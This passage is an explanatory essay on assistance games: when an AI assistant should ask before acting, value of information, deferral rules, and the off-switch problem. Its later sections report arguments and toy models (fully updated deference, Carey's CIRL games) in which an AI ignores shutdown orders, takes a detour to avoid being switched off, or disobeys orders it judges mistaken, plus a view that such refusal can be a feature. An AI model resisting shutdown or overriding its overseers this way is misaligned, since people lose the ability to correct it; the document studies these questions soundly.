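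If losing the guarantee had a payoff of −200 instead of −50, deleting at once would have an expected payoff of −11, so a cautious assistant that could not ask would leave the inbox as it was. Asking would still have an expected payoff of 9, all of it a gain over doing nothing, because it would allow a clean-up that the assistant would otherwise have given up. Check-ins can therefore make an AI more useful as well as less dangerous.

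With the original payoffs of +10 and −50, the value of the question depends on how likely the assistant thinks harm is:

| Chance that deletion does harm | Deleting at once | Asking first | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| One in six | 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 50% | −20 | 5 | 5 |
| 100% | −50 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is most useful at one in six, where the assistant would otherwise be indifferent between deleting the messages and leaving them. It adds nothing at either end of the table. An assistant that is certain the messages are junk expects 10 points whether it asks or not, so it has no reason to avoid the manager but no reason to consult her either. This becomes a serious problem if an AI eventually loses its uncertainty.

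The same pattern appears when U can take a range of values. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which an AI called Rob might book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks every value from −40 to 60 is equally likely, booking at once is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel, and booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. The gain from asking falls from 8 points to half a point, so a small downside to asking could cancel it.

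Making an AI less certain than its evidence justifies can strengthen the incentive but make the AI less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated this effect for an AI that gets a noisy indication of a customer's preferences, and found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. If the inbox assistant doubted everything equally, it might check in every time but propose a useless clean-up.

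### The value of information

The off-switch result closely resembles an older theorem about learning. The *value of information* is how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning something before choosing. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this value is never negative for someone who maximises expected payoff, gives up nothing to learn, and is certain to update their beliefs correctly.

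Neth sketches the proof. Someone who decides now can do no better than choose the option with the highest expected payoff. If they learn an answer first, they can choose the best option for each answer they might get. Their expected payoff is then the probability of each answer times the expected payoff of the best option given that answer, summed over all the answers. This sum cannot be lower than the expected payoff from deciding now, because they could ignore the answer and choose what they would have chosen anyway.

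In the off-switch game, the human's decision reveals whether U is positive or negative, which is all the AI needs to know about U. The manager's yes or no is enough to gain the full 5 points, and she doesn't have to explain what is in the inbox or how much the guarantee is worth.

The theorem also implies that a question has no value for a decision if no answer would change that decision. If the assistant would file the newsletters whatever the manager thought of them, it has no reason to ask whether she enjoys them, even if it is very uncertain.

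### What the proof assumes

The off-switch theorem is a result about a simple model. Together with the value-of-information argument, it relies on these assumptions:

- The AI's only aim is to maximise the human's expected payoff.
- The AI gives the true value of U some probability, and it believes that U could be either positive or negative. (Without the second part, waiting may only tie with another move.)
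- The human knows U and approves the action exactly when U is zero or more.
- The AI knows that she decides this way, and it receives her answer without error.
- The AI updates its belief by the rules of probability and is certain that it will do so.
- Asking is free and immediate, and it changes neither her preferences nor the available options.
- The human knows what the AI is proposing. The AI does exactly that if she approves, and stops if she refuses.
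- The game has a single round, and her decision is the AI's only source of further information about U.

### Computing what the assistant should do

To use an assistance game in a real product, a designer must also find good strategies for it. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that he sees assistance games primarily as an analytical tool. He did not think basing AI systems on them would by itself do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the methods then available could not track an advanced system's uncertainty well enough.

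For years researchers solved only toy assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, a person has a plan for a house, and an AI helps to build it without seeing the plan. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each incorrect block. A standard training method produced an assistant that built almost nothing, apparently because most of its early guesses lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by training a network to predict the house and the person's next moves, then using those predictions to search ahead.

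In tests with a simulated person, the new assistant built about a quarter of each house, and the person had to place or break far fewer blocks. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate one. The new assistant also learned from corrections: after a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke the others itself.

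This assistant could move, place blocks, break them or do nothing, so it had no way to ask a question in words. The study shows that an AI can act well under great uncertainty about a goal, but it does not directly test whether the AI would ask. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the same approach could train a chatbot. The chatbot's messages would be its actions, a task description would be the hidden goal, and a second model would play the user. A third model would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed the task. Because the score would depend on the whole conversation, an early clarifying question could be worth asking. In the usual training, people rate single replies, which discourages a model from using a reply to ask a question.

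*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how well any efficient method could do when a human and an assistant play repeatedly. The human's preference may change from round to round, and the assistant sees only her actions and the resulting payoffs. The paper gives learning algorithms for both players. Over many rounds, their average payoff approaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in the class NP, which nobody has shown. This limit concerns the worst case, so an assistant may do much better in an ordinary office. But the guarantee requires the human to follow her half of the method, which few office managers would do.

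### Learning the goal from one move

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of much easier assistance games, in which the human can use her first move to show the AI exactly what she wants.

Their example is a building puzzle with two possible shapes, A and B. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Only the human knows which shape she wants. She places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

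A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human builds as if she were alone. Someone building shape A alone would have to place a block at the side. Someone building shape B could start with either position, so the robot expects her to start at the side half the time. Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 20%. After seeing a side block, it raises this to only 33%, so it places its own block on top and completes B. If she starts with the top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants B and completes it, so she can't get A either way.

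This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third. If that probability is b, a side block can raise it to at most 2b/(1 + b), no matter how rational the robot assumes the human is. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling.

Their method, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, removes the ceiling by having the robot consider how the person would act if she knew it was learning from her. A person who wanted B would start with the top, because even the simple robot would then understand her, whereas a side block would leave it uncertain. A person who wanted A would start at the side. The robot can therefore infer the intended shape from her first block and complete it, whatever it believed at first.

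For any state and belief, the algorithm works out which actions a person would use to signal each goal. It then checks that no action signals more than one goal and that signalling doesn't leave the person worse off. Lazarski and Fisac call a game that passes both checks "action-separable". Computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player, so the method avoids the heavy computation that planning over beliefs usually requires.

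The main theorem is that in action-separable games with perfectly rational players, the resulting strategies are optimal for the whole game, not just for the next move. The robot knows the goal after one signal, and sending that signal doesn't reduce what the pair can achieve. They can therefore do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start, which is the best any pair can do. The "one round" in the title refers to a single round of reasoning about how each player would best respond to the other.

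*Corrigibility* usually means an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who correct it. Lazarski and Fisac prove the narrower result that the human can convey and achieve any of the possible goals, whatever the robot initially believes. Their setup does not include an off switch.

They tested the method by calculation on the two-shape puzzle, without human participants. They varied the robot's initial belief and how reliably the modelled human chose her best move. As she became more reliable, the ordinary robot's belief in A levelled off at the ceiling, while the new robot's belief approached certainty. But if the robot starts out strongly expecting B and the human expects it to make almost no mistakes, her two moves become nearly equal in value to her. She must then choose extremely reliably for the robot to learn anything from her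 choice.

A robot in an action-separable game doesn't need to ask what the human wants, because the human's first move reveals it. The office manager is on leave, so her assistant has no moves to interpret. Even if she were at her desk, her filing one supplier's invoice might make equal sense whether she wanted to keep all her supplier mail or only that year's. Lazarski and Fisac leave cases like this, where one action fits several goals, to future work. An assistant that could message her would only need to ask which she meant.

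## When a question is worth its cost

The off-switch result assumes that asking has no downside, but a question takes up some of the manager's time and holds up the work until she replies. An AI should therefore ask when the expected benefit of the answer is greater than the loss from the interruption and delay. In the inbox example, her yes or no was worth 5 points on average, so the assistant should ask if that loss is less than 5 points.

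The drawbacks of asking depend on the circumstances. A manager at her desk may need only a few seconds to answer. If she is on leave, she may take a week to reply. That delay hardly matters if the question is about old mail, but it matters a great deal if the assistant is waiting to book a flight whose price is rising.

### Why reversible steps need fewer questions

Suppose the mail program keeps deleted messages for a month before erasing them. If the assistant deletes the guarantee, the manager has to notice and retrieve it, and she loses 5 points instead of 50. Deleting at once now has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5. Asking first still has an expected payoff of 9, so the gain from asking falls to 0.5. A question that costs 1 point is therefore no longer worthwhile.

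The assistant is equally uncertain in both cases, with a 10% chance of harm. When an AI would otherwise go ahead, the gain from asking is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If asking loses 1 point, the assistant should ask about permanent deletion whenever it puts the chance of harm above 2%, but about recoverable deletion only above 20%. This is why engineers require approval for payments, emails and file deletions, and let agents do most other things without asking.

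Designers can also make a question unnecessary by making the step reversible. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended response, the assistant offers to archive the emails instead, so that the user can recover them, and to list the newsletters before unsubscribing. OpenAI also recommends backups and trial runs before irreversible steps.

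OpenAI warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of approving everything, which would make later questions less useful. Anthropic lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the faults it wants its Claude models to avoid.

A step is reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the manager is away for five weeks and the mail program erases deleted messages after a month, she will return too late to recover them. The assistant should then treat the deletion as permanent.

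### Learning to defer

The idea of weighing an error against the downside of avoiding it is much older than AI agents. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a rule Chow published in 1970. A program can classify something or abstain. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a smaller fixed amount, λ, for abstaining. The program should answer only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − λ. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, it should answer when it is at least 90% sure.

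In *learning to defer*, the program hands over cases to an expert, who may also be wrong, instead of abstaining. Designers train the program and its rule for handing over cases together, to minimise the average loss from errors and questions. The best rule is to hand over a case when the program's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking.

A program following this rule will sometimes decide a case without asking, even when it is very unsure. Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of misreading a search filter written in code, and the manager has a 40% chance. Asking her would take up her time and make a mistake more likely. She is a much better judge than the assistant of whether she wants to keep supplier mail, so the assistant should ask her about that.

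Lin and colleagues also describe a method that picks the question expected to reveal the most about what the user wants, and asks it only if that information justifies asking. But the amount of information can be a poor guide to its value. The manager's choice among eight folders for her newsletters would give more information than her yes or no about the deletion, but only her answer about the deletion could prevent the guarantee from being deleted.

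### Asking before it is too late

An agent makes many decisions, and an early one can permanently remove options. Lin and colleagues note that the benefit an agent can still get from deferring is therefore greatest before it commits itself, and may fall as side effects build up. Suppose the assistant has permanently deleted half the messages in random order. Any guarantee among them has a 50% chance of being gone already. If losing the guarantee was the only danger, a question now prevents only half the expected loss, so it is worth about 2.5 points instead of 5, and it will be worth nothing after the last deletion.

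Asking at the start isn't always best either, because the agent may learn something useful as it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats the decision as an optimal-stopping problem, in which an agent chooses at each step whether to hand over the task or continue and gather more evidence. The inbox assistant could sort all 4,000 messages without harming anything, and might find the guarantee as it sorts. The best time to ask is probably after it has sorted the messages and before it deletes any.

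Similarly, under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should ideally raise concerns before starting a task, like a surgeon who declines an operation instead of stopping partway through, because an unfinished action can do more harm than either finishing it or never starting.

Stopping an agent can also spoil work that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a test for when interrupting helps overall. Let p be the share of tasks that would fail without an interruption, r the share of those failures that an interruption would rescue, and d the share of successes that it would ruin. Interrupting helps only if pr > (1 − p)d, or equivalently p > d/(r + d). If interruptions rescue 30% of failures and ruin 10% of successes, they help only when more than a quarter of tasks would fail.

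In settings where agents usually succeeded, most of the harm came from interventions at the first two steps, which rolled back the agent's work when it was often already on the right track. A question that leaves the work intact should do less harm, though a confusing one could still send the agent in the wrong direction.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested step-by-step deferral in simulated household tasks and grid mazes, where one wrong move can ruin the whole attempt. A small language model proposed each action, and a larger model decided instead whenever the small model's uncertainty passed a set threshold. Handing over about 15% of decisions matched the success rate of using the large model throughout. The results show that selective deferral can work, but they don't measure the burden of interrupting a person, because the small model deferred to another AI.

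### Searching, asking or carrying on

An agent may be able to find an answer without asking anyone. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a manager whose AI agents each handle one purchase. Each agent does not know one requirement of its purchase, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may appear in the records of earlier orders.

In each period, an agent can search the records for the missing requirement or do a unit of work that does not depend on it, such as calculating suppliers' costs. It can also send the manager a question and keep working or searching while it waits. She is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If the agent finds the requirement before she answers, it withdraws its question. Each search, notification, answer and period of delay carries a penalty, and the aim is to minimise the expected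 total.

Let p be the initial probability that the records contain the requirement, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The denominator is the probability that the first k searches all fail, either because the requirement is missing or because it is there but none of them finds it. The numerator is the probability that the requirement is there, the first k searches fail to find it, and the next one succeeds.

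Wang and colleagues consider a case with p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, in which the agent has finished its other work and has already sent its question. The agent loses 1 point for an answer and 1 point for each period of delay. The manager is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. A successful search therefore saves 3 points.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the records contain the answer | Chance that the next search finds it | Expected saving from that search |
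|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 43% | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 27% | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 16% | 7.9% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 8.6% | 4.3% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 2.2% | 0.07 |

Each search carries a penalty of 0.1 points, so the agent should keep looking until five searches have failed. The best time to first send the question depends on how much the notification disturbs the manager. If the penalty for a notification is 1.5 points or less, the agent should send the question at once and search while it waits. If the penalty is 3 points, it should search once first, and if it is 8 points, it should wait until three searches have failed.

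Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can have more reason to ask when it has other work to do. If it asks now, the manager can answer while it works, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from that work. In one of their examples, giving the agent a single unit of other work raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number she answers while lowering the total cost, because an agent that can still search after asking has less reason to delay asking.

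### Several agents sharing one manager

The decision becomes harder when several agents need the same person, because each answer makes the other agents wait. Wang and colleagues prove that if each question is scored only on its own task, such as by the task's urgency, no score makes answering the highest-scoring question first the best order in every case.

Their example has three tasks. Each period of delay loses 4 points for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. A search has a 75% chance of finding the missing requirement for A, a 10% chance for B and no chance for C. The manager is always available, and the other agents can search while she answers one question.

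With only A and B, she should answer A first. B's search will probably fail, but making B wait adds few points, so the expected cost after the first period is 0.99 points. Answering B first would carry a 25% chance of leaving the urgent task A unfinished and raise that expected cost to about 1.03 points.

When C joins them, she should answer B first. If she starts with A, B's search will probably fail, leaving both B and C waiting for her, and the expected later cost is 2.04 points. If she starts with B, A's agent will probably find its own answer, which frees her to help C, and the expected later cost is 1.75 points. Neither A nor B has changed, so a score that depends only on those two tasks can't rank A first without C and B first with C.

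Calculating the best order exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then uses the extra loss from sharing the manager within each pair to estimate the loss for the whole group. For instance, suppose the manager is available half the time and two agents can do nothing more without her. If each period of delay loses 4 points on one task and 1 point on the other, the 1-point task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing her adds a loss of 2 points.

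In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the policy cost an average of 0.07% more than the best possible policy, and 1.87% more in the worst case. It reduced costs by an average of 18% compared with always asking, 31% compared with asking in random order, and 29% compared with searching once and then asking. The cost of always asking was 6% above the lowest possible cost when the manager was always available, but 60% above it when she was available only a quarter of the time.

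Most of this improvement came from each agent deciding sensibly whether to search or ask. A simpler policy that did this but ignored the other agents' need for the manager was within 1.24% of the best on average, though it did much worse in some cases. Coordination mattered more in larger groups, saving 12% with 48 tasks.

Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with language-model agents. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver by a deadline it didn't initially know. A search gave it six documents, including drafts, outdated versions and other decoys. The documents contained the correct deadline only if the search had succeeded. The agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly and never mistook a decoy for the real requirement.

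The new policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two others in one. When the human was rarely available and searching had a high cost, its average cost was 11% lower than that of the policy that ignored the other agents. That figure comes from only ten groups of tasks and varied widely between them, but the mathematical model predicted a similar reduction of 9%.

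The human in this study was a script that always returned the right deadline. In the mathematical model, human answers are also always correct, and a successful search always finds the right requirement. Real people sometimes answer wrongly, which makes a question less valuable and may make it worth asking twice.

### How many times to confirm

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, work out how often an AI should ask for confirmation when people make mistakes. Their AI tries to keep people able to achieve a wide range of possible goals, whereas the AI in an assistance game tries to learn what a person wants. An irreversible action takes away someone's chance to change her mind, so this AI has an additional reason to check first.

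In the model, a person wants the AI to do either A or B. She gives an order, and the AI asks her to confirm it a fixed number of times. It obeys if she confirms every time; otherwise, they start again. At each step, she has an independent 10% chance of making a mistake, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. The AI considers only how able she is to reach her goals at that moment.

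With no confirmation, she gets the wrong result one time in ten. With one confirmation, the AI does the wrong thing only if she makes the same mistake twice. In each round, the chance of that is 1%, the chance that she gives the right answer both times is 81%, and the chance that they have to start again is 18%. Combining the chance of success with a penalty for delay gives a score of 0.891 for no confirmation, 0.964 for one, 0.958 for two and 0.941 for three. The AI should therefore ask for confirmation once before acting.

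The best number of confirmations at first rises with her error rate. If she makes a mistake 20% of the time, the same formula gives two. But as her answers become less reliable, she also rejects more of her own correct orders, and the best number eventually falls. At an error rate of 50%, her answers are no better than coin tosses, so the AI should not ask for confirmation at all.

The result depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. Someone who presses the wrong key will probably notice when the assistant asks again, but someone who believes the inbox contains only newsletters will approve the deletion both times. In that case, the assistant would do better to show her the supplier messages than to repeat the question.

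### When the AI misjudges the stakes

All these rules require the AI to estimate how likely its action is to do harm and how bad that harm would be. An AI that gets those estimates wrong will also misjudge when to ask. Suppose the inbox assistant puts the chance of losing something important at 0.1%, when its evidence supports 10%. It then values the manager's answer at only 0.05 points, so it won't ask a question that costs 1 point. It deletes the messages at once, expecting a payoff of 9.94. With a 10% chance of loss, the expected payoff from deleting is only 4, while asking first would have an expected payoff of 8 after subtracting the cost of the question.

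Current agents give some reason for concern. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averages over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in later stages, when an agent may already have done things it cannot undo.

A model's internal signals can identify its mistakes better than chance, but they still miss many. When Piatrashyn and colleagues compared correct and incorrect steps in the household tasks, their best measure rated the incorrect step as more uncertain about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the grid mazes, one small model succeeded 85.5% of the time alone and 95% when it handed over its most uncertain decisions to a larger model. Handing over decisions at random raised its success rate to 93%, so most of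 the improvement came from the larger model's help, whichever decisions it took over.

Wang and colleagues found that their policy usually worked well despite wrong estimates of how likely a search was to succeed or how often the human was available. The average cost stayed within 0.74% of the best possible, although it was 10% higher in the worst case. But their agents never act on a guess about the missing requirement, so the test does not cover an agent that mistakenly treats its information as sufficient and goes ahead.

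A designer can rely less on an AI's own estimates by requiring approval for whole classes of action, such as every permanent deletion. Lin and colleagues suggest that such broad but reliable categories may limit the worst harm when an agent's confidence is inaccurate. Someone still has to classify the actions correctly. If the designer counts moving mail to the deleted folder as reversible, the assistant can move the guarantee there without asking, and the mail program will erase it a month later.

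## When the AI believes it has nothing left to learn

An AI in an assistance game asks people only because it may learn from the answer. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it no longer has that reason to ask, or to let anyone switch it off. This does no harm if the AI has learned the right goal, but if it has learned a wrong one, people can no longer count on being able to correct it.

### When it is right to stop asking

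Suppose the inbox assistant reads most of the 4,000 messages while the manager is away and finds only newsletters. The chance that deleting them all does harm falls from 10% to 1%. Asking first now averages 9.9 points, before subtracting anything for the question, and deleting at once averages 9.4, so her answer is worth only half a point. If a question takes away 1 point, the assistant should delete the messages without asking. It may still lose the guarantee, but if the 1% is accurate, asking every time would lose her more points on average than the rare mistake.

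*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern in simulations. A human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and sometimes orders a poor one. The robot treats each order as evidence about her goal, but may disobey it. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on an accurate belief does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better if the human makes mistakes. An AI can therefore become less obedient because it has learned well. The proof assumes that the robot's model of the human's possible goals is correct.

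### From learning to resisting shutdown

The problem of *fully updated deference* is that an AI which defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn. The argument comes from *updated deference*, a text associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has four premises:

1. The AI defers to people only because they know something about its goal that it does not.
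2. At some point, the AI will have learned all it expects to learn about that goal.
3. The goal it then pursues may still differ from what people want.
4. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

The text starts with a case in which deference works. An AI thinks that one of three goals is right and that people know which one. It begins to pursue the likeliest, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and infers that this goal was wrong. It could carry on, pick one of the other two, pursue a compromise between them, or shut down and leave the task to people. If the two remaining goals conflict completely, picking one or compromising achieves on average half of what the AI could achieve if it knew the right goal. Shutting down is better if people would achieve more than that. With a hundred equally likely goals, people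 would need to achieve only more than 1%, so the AI would defer even to people far less capable than itself.

But the AI could instead stay on, find out which goal is right, and then pursue it with its full ability. It expects this to work better than handing over to less capable people, whichever goal turns out to be right. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on the game that an AI with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

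A willingness to ask questions may not help. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to switch it off, pointing out that it doesn't know which colour they like. It asks them, learns that they like red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI wanted the answer and used it correctly, but its mistake was making paperclips at all, which it never asked about.

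An AI can stop learning before it is certain. In a debate with Russell, reproduced in Alexander's post, Yudkowsky says that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts. It then averages over the possibilities it can't rule out, as the inbox assistant did when it had no way to ask, and behaves like an AI with a fixed goal.

The premise about resisting early depends on a feature of rational belief. People who can predict which way future evidence will move their opinion should change it now. If an AI can predict that all the evidence would lead it to run things without human interference, it should act now as though it had seen that evidence. *updated deference* suggests that roughly human-level reasoning would be enough to work this out. It also allows that an AI with a limited task, such as tidying an inbox, might not clash with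 people at all, because it has little to gain from protecting its future.

Designers may not be able to keep the AI deferring to people by giving it doubts that it could never resolve. The AI defers because it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right goal, and if it does, the AI can learn the goal by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing because it serves every possible goal fairly well, the AI could probably serve all those goals better itself. And if people know no more about the goal than the AI does, it has no reason to defer to them.

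The AI would keep deferring only if it believed that its final conclusion would be wrong, even after accounting for that belief. *updated deference* compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tells someone choosing between two cities that death awaits them in whichever they choose. It presents the comparison as a direction for research and offers no design based on it.

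### How a wrong goal survives the evidence

Suppose the assistant is wrong about what the manager wants. Its model counts freed storage space as a benefit but omits the value of papers she might need years later, so the assistant values losing the guarantee at +2 when the true value is −50. It still thinks there is a 10% chance that the guarantee is in the inbox, so it calculates the expected payoff of deleting at once as 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. It has also noticed that she never lets anyone delete a guarantee, so it expects her to refuse if there is one. It therefore calculates the expected payoff of asking as 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0. The assistant deletes the messages without asking, even if there is no penalty for asking. The true expected payoffs are 4 for deleting and 9 for asking.

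In the off-switch proof, asking a free question never lowers the expected payoff, because the AI takes a refusal as proof that the action would do harm. This assistant instead takes a refusal as a mistake that would leave the manager 2 points worse off. It is no more certain than before about what the inbox contains, but the guarantee still fails because the assistant has no doubt about what losing the inbox would mean.

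If the assistant had a slight doubt about the +2, the manager could correct it. Suppose it gave the true value, −50, a 1% chance and assumed that she answers wrongly 1% of the time. Her refusal to let it delete the guarantee would be 99 times as likely if the true value were −50 as if it were +2, so the probability of −50 would rise from 1% to 50%. But if the assistant initially gave −50 a 0% chance, that probability would stay at 0% however many times she refused. This is *misspecification*, an error in the AI's model of human wishes or behaviour that further evidence cannot correct, because the truth is not among the options it considers.

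The assistant can explain those thousand refusals only as habit or error. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that working out both what people want and how rational they are from their behaviour requires further assumptions. A manager who won't delete old guarantees may need them, or she may just dislike throwing things away. If the designers' assumptions rule out that she needs them, the assistant will take every refusal as evidence that she dislikes throwing things away.

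### Carey's examples

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of small games to show how such an error stops the off switch from working. (CIRL abbreviates the original name for assistance games.) At each step, a human recommends an action and the AI decides whether to take it.

The AI chooses between a safe path, worth 1 point to the human, and a risky path, worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so she either gains 2 points or loses 50 on the risky path. In 10% of cases, the AI's code contains a sign error. The faulty AI believes the risky path is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, and it doesn't know its formula could be wrong.

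A faulty AI takes the risky path whatever the human recommends. Half the time θ is 1, so 5% of all games end with a loss of 50, which lowers her average score by 2.5 points. She can gain at most 2 points in each of the other games, which raises her average by at most 1.9, so she loses points on average.

Her protest has no effect because the AI treats it as a random mistake. The AI assumes that she recommends the best action at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Under its faulty formula, the risky path is best whether θ is 0 or 1, so it concludes that she must have picked at random if she recommends the safe path. A random pick is equally likely for either value of θ, so the AI's belief stays at 50–50. An onlooker who heard her protest ten times would start to suspect that the formula was wrong, but the AI has no other formula to consider.

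Carey then let the human order a shutdown, worth 0 points, after the AI had started down the risky path. The table shows how a faulty AI behaves in each version of the game and the human's highest possible average score, including games in which the AI works properly.

| Version of the game | What the faulty AI does | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | A loss |
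| The code forces the AI to obey | Shuts down | A gain of 0.9 |
| The code forces the AI to obey, but the AI can take a detour on which she cannot give the order | Takes the detour | A loss |
| The detour exists, and the AI gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working AI | 0 |
| The detour costs the AI a little, and shutting down earns it as much as it expected from continuing | Shuts down | A gain |
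| The detour benefits the AI a little, and shutting down earns it as much as it expected from continuing | Takes the detour | A loss |

The human gains 0.9 by recommending the safe path and ordering a shutdown if the AI ignores her. A working AI follows the recommendation and earns her 1 point, while a faulty one shuts down when ordered and earns her 0. The detour removes this gain because the faulty AI accounts for her occasional mistakes and takes the detour to avoid being shut down by one.

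The theorems about deference assume that the AI draws the right conclusions about θ from the evidence. Carey's faulty AI starts with the right probabilities for θ but the wrong formula for what θ means, so its belief never moves towards the truth. Carey adds that wrong starting probabilities or a wrong discount rate could cause the same problem.

Smaller errors can have a similar effect. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that acts on its best estimate of the human's goal follows an order only if some goal in its model could justify it. Suppose the assistant assumes that the manager's payoff either rises or falls steadily with the number of messages it deletes. The best plan is then to delete everything or nothing. If she tells it to delete half, it won't, because no goal in its model would make that the best choice.

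Milli and colleagues suggested that an AI could test its own model. It would follow orders for a while, check how well it had predicted them, and keep obeying if its predictions were poor. Carey replied that the test fails if the AI cannot tell two actions apart. For example, an assistant might treat archiving and deleting as the same action. It could perfectly predict that the manager will archive her old mail every Friday, pass its own test, and then delete everything.

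Carey chose the numbers to make the error matter, and a flipped sign is about as bad as a coding error can be. The examples prove that uncertainty about θ gives no protection against a mistake of this kind, but they don't show how often real systems would contain one. As a remedy, Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, one of several designs that do not rely on the AI's uncertainty.

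### Whether refusing shutdown is always a fault

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement about whether ignoring some shutdown commands is a useful feature in an AI, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey argues. Some defenders of assistance games think people may want an assistant that sometimes declines to shut down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Adults also give orders in panic or anger that they would later regret, and an AI that knew them well could serve them better by disobeying those orders.

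Defenders also expect a well-designed AI to be slow to stop learning. If it has a billion years to improve the world, spending a thousand of them to settle one question about human wishes uses only a millionth of that time. The delay is worthwhile if the answer has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that follows. An AI that patient should learn even subtle wishes correctly, as long as its model can represent them.

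According to this reply, the AI does eventually stop deferring, but people lose nothing by it if the AI has the right goal. That seems correct, and the assistant that skipped a question worth half a point is a small example. But Carey's faulty AI also concludes that the human is making a mistake, and its reasoning looks as sound to it as the car's does to the car. When the human cannot tell which kind of AI she has, she needs an off switch to protect herself, and a switch that works only if the AI agrees with her does not do that. A patient AI doesn't solve this either, because it could spend its thousand years studying people without letting them turn it off.

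### Whether the AI must end up with a wrong goal

Russell rejects the premise that the AI's final goal may be badly wrong. He objects in Alexander's post that the paperclip AI is completely certain of something absurd. This could happen only if its designers had told it that people want paperclips in one of several colours and given every other goal zero probability. An AI that started with a broad range of possible goals would narrow them down gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way.

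Other defenders go further and argue that if the true goal is among the AI's candidates and the AI reasons well, it is probably right when it concludes that people would be worse off if they shut it down. More capable AIs should also make fewer mistakes of this kind. On this view, fully updated deference combines misspecification with the worry that developers will favour AIs that act effectively over AIs with accurate beliefs, and is not a separate argument against building uncertain AIs.

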